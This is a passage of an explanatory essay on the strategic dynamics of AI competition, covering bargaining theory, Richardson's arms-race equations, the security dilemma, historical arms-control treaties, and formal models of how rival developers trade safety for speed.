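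A reckless laboratory is in Matthew's position. If it cares less about a shared disaster than its rival does, it has less to lose from an all-out race and can demand more for slowing down. A laboratory that counts harm to strangers as its own loss has more to lose from racing, so more deals are acceptable to it, but it gets a smaller share under the Nash solution.

An equal split avoids rewarding threats, but the stronger side may not accept it. If A has a 0.7 chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, both prefer a deal only when A's share is between 0.6 and 0.8, so A would rather fight than take half. The two sides may also appeal to different principles of fairness. China could claim equal status as a great power, while the United States could point to its fivefold lead in computing power. If each insists on its own principle, they may find it harder to agree than two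 players who care only about their shares.

Thomas Schelling showed that people can also settle on an option simply because it stands out. Goldstein recounts Schelling's example of a coastline, which makes a better limit in war than an arbitrary line inland because both sides can recognise it and notice when someone crosses it. Similarly, a ban on AI systems that do research without human supervision might hold better than an arbitrary cap on computing power, if inspectors could tell when a company had broken the ban.

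### When a value is not for sale

Some people refuse to trade certain things, whatever they are offered. Suppose B regards any compromise over the prize as a betrayal, and feels it as a loss of m. B will now accept only if x is less than p + b − m, which narrows the range of deals both sides would accept from a + b to a + b − m. If a and b are each 0.1, the range disappears once m reaches 0.2, even though the prize is as easy to divide as before.

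Powell cites Ron Hassner's argument that people often see sacred places as indivisible, and Stacie Goddard's argument that the way leaders justify their claims to territory makes it seem indivisible. Offering money may make such disputes harder to settle. In a 2007 study of Israeli settlers and Palestinians, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found that adding material benefits to a proposed compromise made people who held the disputed values sacred more hostile to it, while adding a symbolic sacrifice by the other side made them less hostile.

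If such attitudes carry over to AI, a government that regards its sovereignty as sacred may take an offer of shared profits as an insult, and respond better to recognition as an equal partner. Amodei holds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. If American leaders treated that view as absolute, they would have to reject even a joint project that made both countries safer.

A sacred value can make a deal easier if both sides hold it. If each government thought it unforgivable to gamble with the survival of humanity, it would consider an all-out race worse, and the bargaining range would widen. Sacred values, whether they help or hinder a deal, may be hard to give up once leaders have defended them in public. A president who tells voters that the nation must win the AI race or perish will find it difficult to accept a deal that gives the nation only a share of the gains.

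## Arms races: when arming for safety makes both sides less safe

In the bargaining examples, each side's strength was fixed. Real rivals can build up their strength, and each may do so only because the other has. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, tried to describe this process with a pair of equations. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) explains how they have shaped the study of arms races ever since.

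### Richardson's equations

Let x be A's stock of arms and y be B's. Richardson assumed that the stocks change over time at these rates:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reactions, k and l, measure how strongly each side responds to the other's arms. The burdens, a and b, measure how much the expense of each side's own arms slows its further arming. The grievances, g and h, represent hostility that does not depend on either side's arms. The two sides settle into a stable balance only if the product of the burdens exceeds the product of the reactions (ab > kl).

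Suppose both reactions are 1, both burdens are 2 and both grievances are 1. When each stock is 1, the reaction adds 1, the burden subtracts 2 and the grievance adds 1, so neither side changes its stock. If both reactions rise to 3, their product is 9, which exceeds the burdens' product of 4, so the race never settles. The table shows each side's stock if both start with no arms.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
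|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions of 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Reactions of 3 | 0 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 19 | 54 |

Even contented rivals can end up in a runaway race. With the reactions still at 3 but both grievances changed to −1, each side would disarm if the other had no arms. The balance at 1 remains, but it is unstable. Both sides disarm completely if they start at 0.9 and arm without limit if they start at 1.1. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, Richardson saw a moral dilemma here. He thought much of what people condemn as aggression is really defensiveness, and it is hard to tell which of the two is driving a rival.

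A third rival can upset a balance between two. If two sides each have a reaction of 1.5, a burden of 2 and a grievance of 1, their arms settle at a level of 2. If an identical third side joins, each side reacts to two rivals. Its combined reaction of 3 exceeds its burden of 2, so all three race. Several AI laboratories watch one another closely, so a deal that would steady any two of them might not steady the whole group.

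Richardson tested the equations on the years before 1914. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increases fitted the prediction very closely, but there were only four data points. Smith notes that military spending can also grow exponentially for domestic reasons, such as pressure from the arms industry, even if neither side reacts to the other. Later studies found only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern apparently broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

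The equations leave out budget limits, foresight and the decision to go to war. Richardson said they described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) called this treatment of nations a caricature and added a term for submissiveness, since a heavily armed rival may overawe a country instead of provoking it. Of the three great arms races the article counted, two had ended in war, in 1914 and 1939. The third, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was still going on and later ended without a direct war between them.

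### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis studied rivals who think before they act. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, he defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them, and often overlooked that their own fleet left German trade exposed.

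Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. The other is whether anyone can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to tell apart** | Most dangerous: peaceful states must arm as aggressors do | Arming still causes alarm, but both sides can be fairly safe |
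| **Easy to tell apart** | Attack is tempting, but an aggressor's preparations give warning | Safest: peaceful states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

Leaders can misjudge both variables. In 1914, many of them expected a quick attack to win the war, but their armies then spent years in trenches that favoured the defender. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) uses a formal model and historical cases to argue that an advantage for offence leads to better outcomes under some conditions. AI does poorly on at least the second variable. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's systems, and a rival cannot see which the owner intends.

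Jervis also stressed how much harm a state suffers if its rival exploits it. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see what its rival does. In the stag hunt, a player must be 80 percent sure of its rival because it gets 0 if it holds back alone. If it got 1.5 instead, because it could recover from falling behind, 50 percent would be enough. Americans argued over the hydrogen bomb in these terms. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could withstand the Soviet Union getting ahead for a while, whereas supporters thought catastrophe would then be all but certain.

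Officials can describe their choices in a way that leaves out the option of restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It ranked the outcomes if Britain built a railway, if Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### How small doubts spread

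Even when both states prefer restraint, a very small doubt can grow until an arms race is certain, as Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. Suppose each government belongs to a population with different levels of nervousness, and nobody can see how nervous its rival is:

1. 2 percent of governments will arm whatever their rival does.
2. Another 3 percent will arm if there is a 2 percent chance that their rival will. The chance is now 5 percent.
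3. Another 5 percent will arm at that level of risk, which brings the chance to 10 percent.
4. If each increase keeps alarming enough of the remaining governments, in the end they all arm.

Every government can follow this reasoning before anyone has built a weapon, so the race begins at once. Fear keeps spreading only if governments' tolerance for risk varies enough that, at each step, another government is on the edge of arming. In the stag hunt, every player tolerates a risk of up to 20 percent, so a 2 percent doubt spreads no further.

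Talk can help here, despite Aumann's objection to promises in a stag hunt. Baliga and Sjöström describe three types of government. A very tough one always arms, a normal one arms only if it is almost sure its rival will, and a fairly tough one wants above all to match its rival. The first two send a friendly message because it gives them the best chance of an unarmed rival. The fairly tough government sends a hostile one, which makes its rival more likely to arm but lets the government know what to expect. The messages therefore carry some information, and if very tough governments are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from certainty to almost zero.

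Diplomacy has a mixed record in arms races. Britain proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913, and Germany refused. In 1935, Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's, but he did not intend to respect the limit. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. According to the theory, talks cannot help when a first strike brings a large advantage.

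A state may also hold back for fear of starting a race. In *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) adds this fear to Baliga and Sjöström's model by repeating the game over many periods, and offers the fear as a reason why so few countries have built nuclear weapons. In the same model, having more pacifist states, which never arm, makes cooperation harder to sustain, because an aggressive state is less likely to face a response.

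The repeated race game gives a similar result. Suppose that a share z of the players are pacifists, who always hold back, and the rest use permanent retaliation. A self-interested player that cannot tell them apart will hold back only if w(1 − z) ≥ 1/2, where w is again the weight on the next round. If w is 3/4, it will hold back as long as no more than a third of the players are pacifists. Above that share, racing gives a higher average payoff. A laboratory that makes an unconditional moral commitment to hold back may therefore make others less likely to do so, whereas one that will respond to a breach makes them more likely to.

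But a tough response does not always deter. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that toughness provokes the other side to be tough too when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness tends to make the other side back off, as in the game of chicken.

### When nobody is mistaken

In a standard security dilemma, peaceful states arm because they are unsure of each other's motives. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) describes a different mechanism, which works even if both sides know everything. A state that arms to deter an attack has less money left for other things in peacetime, so peace is worth less to it. Its rival must then arm more to deter it, and so on. Each side's arms make the other worse off even if nobody uses them.

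Suppose that A and B each have an income of 100 a year. War would give A an even chance of taking both incomes, with no rival left to arm against, but would cost A the equivalent of 20 a year whether it won or lost. War is then worth 80 to A on average, so A prefers peace as long as it spends less than 20 a year on arms. If A spends 5, peace is worth 95 to it, and B can deter it by keeping A's chance of winning to 57.5 percent or less. If A spends 15, peace is worth only 85, and B must keep that chance to 52.5 percent or less.

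A moral preference can slow this process. If A's leaders thought conquest was wrong, and this mattered to them as much as a loss of 10, B could deter them when they spend 15 on arms as easily as it could deter leaders without scruples who spend only 5. B could then save money, and peace would become more attractive to B too. But B has to know about A's scruples, so the two sides again face the problem of trust.

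### Do arms races lead to war?

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, came to believe that great armaments lead inevitably to war. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that the peacemakers of 1919 agreed with Grey and made disarmament one of the aims of the League of Nations. Events in the 1930s seemed to support the opposite conclusion, because Britain, France and the United States had failed to keep up with Germany, Italy and Japan in armaments.

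Political scientists have since counted how often arms races end in war. In 1979, Michael Wallace found that disputes between major powers nearly always ended in war if an arms race had come first, and hardly ever did otherwise. Critics could not reproduce Wallace's measure of an arms race. They also objected that most of the wars in the study came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into many disputes between pairs of countries. Paul Diehl counted again in 1983 and found no clear relationship. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to resolve the disagreement by combining the rival measures and samples. The last row shows one of those comparisons.

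| Study | Disputes after an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

On Sample's figures, a dispute is about three times as likely to end in war if it follows an arms race. But nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them. It is unclear how much of the added risk arms races cause, because states that expect to fight have good reason to arm beforehand. An agreement to limit arms may do little to prevent war if the quarrel behind the race continues.

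### Three agreements and what became of them

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, roughly in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. It capped these ships at 35,000 tons each, paused the building of new ones for ten years and restricted new fortifications in much of the Pacific. The five powers scrapped many ships, some unfinished. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

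The governments wanted to save money, and American codebreakers had learned from Japanese telegrams that Tokyo would accept the lower ratio if pressed. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building those until a further treaty in 1930. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio as a mark of inferiority. Japan wanted to change the balance of power and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The treaty had slowed one of the most expensive arms races of its time for over a decade.

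The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. Each relied on its own satellites to check the other. The reasoning for limiting defences was that a country with a good shield might dare to strike first, so its rival would build more missiles to get through. When American officials raised the idea of limiting defences in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reportedly protested that defence was moral and offence immoral.

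The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. In 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived because the Americans had seen the radar from space and one radar did not change the balance. It ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice, citing the threat from smaller hostile states. Russia responded by abandoning a separate treaty on nuclear missiles that had never come into force.

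The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, came closest to a moral commitment. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other states. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but it doesn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had stopped.

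Nixon's decision was only partly a sacrifice, because his advisers thought biological weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones. This made it easier for the United States to keep its word after others broke theirs. Of the three agreements, the convention is the most like a pause in AI development, because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, and outsiders struggle to tell which. Nearly every country has joined, and none openly defends biological weapons, but the norm did not stop a government that could cheat in secret.

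### Taboo or deterrence?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence explains much of this, but it does not easily explain why the United States held back in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, or why the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Their enemies in those wars had no nuclear weapons of their own. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed, and many officials came to see nuclear weapons as abhorrent and their use as almost unthinkable.

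Strategic reasons could have produced the same restraint. Commanders often lacked suitable targets, allies would have objected, and a country that used the bomb would have set a precedent that others could follow. The moral and strategic reasons are hard to separate. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed. They did not share the moral view, but other people did, and how those people would react gave them a strategic reason not to use the bomb.

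Public opinion may be a weak basis for the nuclear taboo. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60 percent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. This suggests that many people weigh their moral objection to nuclear weapons against other concerns and can abandon it when the stakes are high, though answers about an imagined war do not show how leaders would behave in a real one.

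Fear of retaliation played a clearer role with chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to reply in kind. In the Second World War, Germany had nerve agents but did not use them on the battlefield, partly because its leaders wrongly thought that the Allies had them too. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Iraq against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and Syria against rebel areas. Most of the victims could not respond in kind, and moral revulsion alone was not enough to protect them. Yet the governments that used gas generally denied it, and by 2023 the members of the later Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors, had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

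Moral norms thus seem to work best when breaking them also carries a penalty. They helped to attach penalties to nuclear and chemical attacks, partly because such attacks are hard to conceal and everyone can recognise them as violations. But both taboos concern the use of weapons, and neither stopped the superpowers from building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. A moral commitment to pace AI would have to restrain development itself.

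### Is there an AI arms race?

Smith defines an arms race as a lasting rivalry between two hostile powers that compete to acquire military capability. The competition between the United States and China over AI for drones, targeting and cyberattacks fits it reasonably well. The wider race to build advanced AI differs from the definition in three ways.

First, arms races have no finish line, as the historian Joseph Maiolo has pointed out, but an AI race may have one. A navy that falls behind can usually build more ships. In Balsgaard's model, states hold back because they fear starting a race. If an AI race can produce a decisive winner, that fear will be weakest when the stakes are highest.

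Second, most advanced AI is built by private companies that expect to profit from it. Taxpayers get tired of paying for warships, but a better model can bring in revenue that pays for the next one. In Richardson's terms, profit lowers the burden. If each side has a reaction of 1 and a burden of 2, the race levels off. If revenue cuts each burden to 0.5, the product of the burdens falls to 0.25, below the reactions' product of 1, and the race escalates without limit, although neither side has become more hostile. Investors can still lose patience, so the burden may return.

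The third difference is that the technology itself may endanger everyone, including those who build it. A battleship in harbour poses little threat to the country that owns it, and accidents with nuclear weapons have so far been local. The risk of a shared disaster gives each side in an AI race a reason to slow down that Britain and Germany did not have. That risk raises the burden only if leaders believe in it and weigh it against their own progress. A burden of 4 would be enough to steady two rivals with reactions of 3.

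Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, objected to the phrase "AI arms race" in 2021, arguing that military spending on AI was too small a part of defence budgets to count as one. He did see a danger that countries would rush unsafe systems into service. Another objection is that much of AI is useful to everyone, so a medical advance in Shanghai need not be a loss for Boston.

Talk of an arms race may also help to cause one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race for AI supremacy could encourage developers to neglect safety and make cooperation harder. In the stag hunt, politicians' talk of an arms race could push a player's confidence that its rival will cooperate below the 80 percent it needs. The player would then race, which would give its rival real evidence that the politicians were right.

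Avoiding the phrase "arms race" would not remove the rivalry, and governments already treat AI as a matter of national power. The phrase makes most sense for military uses of AI, where the history of arms control is the best guide, while "commercial and strategic race" better describes the rest.

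## Why competitors cut safety work

The risk of a shared disaster gives every rival a reason to be cautious, but caution takes time, and a rival who spends less time on it may win. In the games discussed so far, players could only hold back or race, whereas real developers decide how long to test a model, how much computing power to give to safety research, and how soon to release. Most formal work on these decisions builds on one short paper about teams racing to create the first powerful AI.

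### Lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a fixed capability and chooses only its safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that the AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that hits every team.

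A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity. At enmity 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams who know each other's capabilities, and A leads B by d. If A chooses safety level s, B can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to B on average. B can also overtake A by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which is worth almost s − d. B therefore accepts defeat if

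(1 − e)s ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e

The leader, A, wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by enmity (d/e), or to 1 if d/e is more than 1. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | A's safety level | Risk of disaster | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
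| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |

At enmity 0.4, both teams would do better if each raised its safety level by 0.3. A would still win, and the risk of disaster would fall from 50 to 20 percent. But B could then overtake A by cutting its own safety level slightly, which would raise B's payoff from 0.48 to almost 0.6. As in the prisoner's dilemma, neither team can trust the other to stay at the higher level.

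### Where ethics enters

A team's ethics can lower its enmity in two ways. If a team with enmity 1 starts to care about its rival, and gives the rival's payoff a weight of 0.6, the rival's safe victory becomes worth 0.6 to it and its enmity falls to 0.4. Concern for everyone else can have the same effect. Suppose the team rates a disaster 1.5 below losing because of the harm to others, so that disaster is worth −1.5, losing 0 and winning 1. The gap between winning and losing is then 1 out of the 2.5 between winning and disaster, which is again an enmity of 0.4. With a lead of 0.2, either change in B's ethics would cut the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 percent.

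Moral convictions can also raise enmity. A government that believes a rival would use AI to entrench tyranny has a moral reason to fear the rival's victory, and will accept more risk to prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues excluded cases where enmity exceeds 1, meaning a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. They recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

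The formula depends on the laggard's enmity, because B's temptation to overtake limits A's safety. A leader who becomes more generous towards its rival will still cut its own safety to d/e if it wants to stay ahead.

A moral commitment by the leader has a different effect. Suppose A will accept nothing less than complete safety, and B knows this. If B's enmity is above 0.2, B overtakes A with a safety level just below 0.8. A loses, but the risk of disaster is only about 20 percent. Letting B win reduces A's payoff only from 0.5 to 0.48 when both teams have an enmity of 0.4, but from 0.2 to 0 when both have an enmity of 1.

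The case for A holding back depends on there being only one rival. If there is a third team, C, exactly as capable as B, then once A drops out of contention, B and C each cut precautions to get ahead of the other until neither takes any, and disaster is certain. A would have kept the world safer by racing. Whether a leader should hold back on principle therefore depends partly on who its rivals are and how closely matched they are with each other.

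### More competitors

Even without a principled leader, extra teams usually raise the risk. If two teams have random capabilities between 0 and 1, the better one leads by 1/3 on average. With five teams, the average lead shrinks to 1/6, and at enmity 1 the average risk of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent.

As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take the most risk in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. If capability ranges from 0 to 4 and enmity is 0.4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from about 4 percent to about 2 percent.

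*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

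In a simplified example, AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 10. Otherwise, the winner gains 5 and the other firms gain nothing. Winning is worth −2.5 on average, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −5, while one that joins with an even chance of winning can expect −3.75. This reason for joining disappears if the firm's entry makes the race much more dangerous, which in this example means pushing the risk above 60 percent.

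Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This reasoning could explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AI, and why they may sincerely want regulation that binds everyone. Each firm can also use it as an excuse, but the excuse holds only as long as the other firms use it too.

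The same researchers found that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution, and that all of them may gain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about one laboratory acting alone, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan imagines three laboratories advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set in their joint interest, would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. Requiring each laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, would cut the risk only to about 54 percent.

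These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, then set the intensity of competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed.

### Knowing who is ahead

Rivals can be more dangerous when they know more about each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know no team's capability, including their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams.

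| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.4, capability from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 52% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 35% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that cannot tell whether cutting corners will decide the race has less reason to cut them. When a team knows its own capability, also knowing its rival's can raise or lower the risk. In the first column, this knowledge makes the leader take risks whenever the rival is close, even if both teams are strong. In the second, a team that knows it is at least 0.4 ahead can choose complete safety, whereas a team that doesn't know its rival's capability will take some risk however strong it is.

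All this assumes that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that also involves luck. Two states again choose how much safety to give up, but a higher score only makes victory more likely, by an amount that depends on the race's decisiveness, m.

Take two equally capable rivals who know they are equal. If one cuts its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by mδ/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so it gains mδes/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and now runs an extra risk of δ when it does, which costs it δ/2. The gain and the loss balance at

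s = 2/(me)

or at complete safety if 2/(me) is more than 1.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning after cutting safety by 0.1 | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% | 75% |

In the original model, two evenly matched teams would take no precautions at all. If luck has enough influence on who wins the race, even bitter rivals can be completely safe, because cutting corners improves their chances so little. As the influence of luck disappears, the leader's safety level returns to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams.

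Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that letting rivals see each other's capabilities makes the race safer unless it is highly decisive, meaning that success depends closely on effort. Seeing rivals' capabilities discourages states that are far behind but alarms those that are close, and the first effect is stronger in less decisive races. In one of their examples, public knowledge of capabilities becomes the more dangerous condition once m, the measure of decisiveness, passes about 6.

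The Cold War offers examples of how information about a rival can affect the speed of a race. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Better information might have slowed the Americans down. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 sped them up by showing Washington that it was in a close race. These cases fit the theory, but they are better evidence of how fast states build than of how much safety they give up.

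The risk also grows if losers can cause disasters. If both rivals' precautions count equally, neither knows its own capability, and enmity is 1, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This is because being careful sets a rival back just as much in the race but affects only half the danger. This case probably fits AI laboratories better, since their models can cause harm during development whether or not they finish first.

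Publishing research is different from revealing who is ahead. Gan argues that if every laboratory released its findings at once, none could gain a lead, and all would slow to the pace set by a common rule. But in practice, laboratories would withhold some findings and publish others late.

### Leaders and laggards

Under the lead-over-enmity formula, the closest races are the most dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that this need not be true when rivals can wait. In each period of their model, a state either deploys the technology or waits to understand it better, and it can deploy a powerful version or a weaker, safer one. A state that is behind may catch up while it waits.

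A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or does not much mind losing. It is dangerous when it is hostile and its technology is just good enough to win if it gambles on deploying early. If it caught up, the risk would fall because it could use an equally powerful version that it understood better. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This result assumes that a state can win from behind, and it largely holds even if waiting never makes the technology completely safe.

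Stafford and colleagues also showed that safety research can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage if it has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. At a slightly higher risk the laggard holds off, and above about 20 percent the leader waits too. Research that lowered the risk of each deployment from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once states are willing to deploy the most powerful version at every stage, any further improvement in safety helps. In this model, safety research and closing the gap can make matters worse, but lowering enmity never does.

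If China is a capable laggard in this sense, slowing its progress with export controls might make it more reckless, unless it fell so far behind that it gave up. Helping it catch up might make it more careful. The researchers warn against drawing such advice directly from the model, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than managing the gap between rivals.

### Cheaper chips and subsidies for the careful

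Governments and cloud providers can influence the race through the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who choose how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but may make its system harder to keep safe.

Whether higher chip prices make the race safer depends on θ, a measure of how steeply safety gets harder as performance improves. Suppose that, for a system of given performance, quadrupling the computing power used for safety doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, and that quadrupling the computing power used for performance doubles performance. If θ is 1.5, doubling both amounts of computing power lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16 percent, so a higher chip price makes the race safer. If θ is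 0.5, doubling both raises the odds by about 19 percent, so a higher price makes the race more dangerous. Under these assumptions, the effect of a higher price reverses at θ = 1.

A very large subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster as small as desired, because nobody else can compete and the winner can be careful without losing its lead. But this holds only if developers value winning and not speed itself. A company that earns more for each month it releases earlier would still hurry.

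Jensen and colleagues found that when two developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidize the less worried one, because falling behind leads a reckless developer to cut more corners and a careful one to cut fewer. A moral preference for caution can thus make a laboratory a worse candidate for a subsidy than its rival. Subsidizing the more careful developer is right if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is almost effortless. These results come from solving many numerical cases, not from a general proof.

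Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly found that the effect of more resources depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, where firms race despite expecting to lose from AGI, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

In most of these models, somebody must win the race. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms in Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models decide only once, so they can't respond when a rival slows down. Roussel and colleagues use a similar tradeoff between safety and speed to study when states would choose a moratorium.

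### When safety pays

Almost all these results depend on safety work slowing a developer down, which it often does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful competitors, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse or hard to trace.

But some safety work makes a product better. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained on human feedback to those of a model a hundred times its size without that training. Researchers had developed this kind of training partly to make AI do what people want, and it also gave companies something they could sell.

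Business customers may pay for safety too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies AI to other firms, which lose money when the AI fails. If a thousand customers would each save $10,000 a year from a safer model, the supplier could charge up to $10 million more for it. Competition among the customers generally leads the supplier to invest more in safety. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that companies' business strategies can raise or lower their customers' demand for safety.

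Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may instead wait too long to learn from their rivals' experience.

Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by c, instead of by 1 as in the original model. To overtake A, B must cut its safety to just below s − d/c, so A, the leader, can maintain a safety level of d/(ce). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 80 percent when c is 1, 60 percent when c is 0.5, and zero when c is 0.2 or less. Halving the amount by which safety slows a team down reduces the risk as much as halving enmity. If safety speeds a team up, c is negative and both teams choose complete safety, however much they dislike each other.

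The advice about chips also changes when safety gets easier as systems improve, because cheaper computing power then makes the race safer and a tax on it would do harm.

Developers face pressure both to release models quickly and to be careful. One of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicted that competition would push firms to release models even when they knew that severe harm was likely. Another expected developers to be careful because they want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that turned many Americans against nuclear power.

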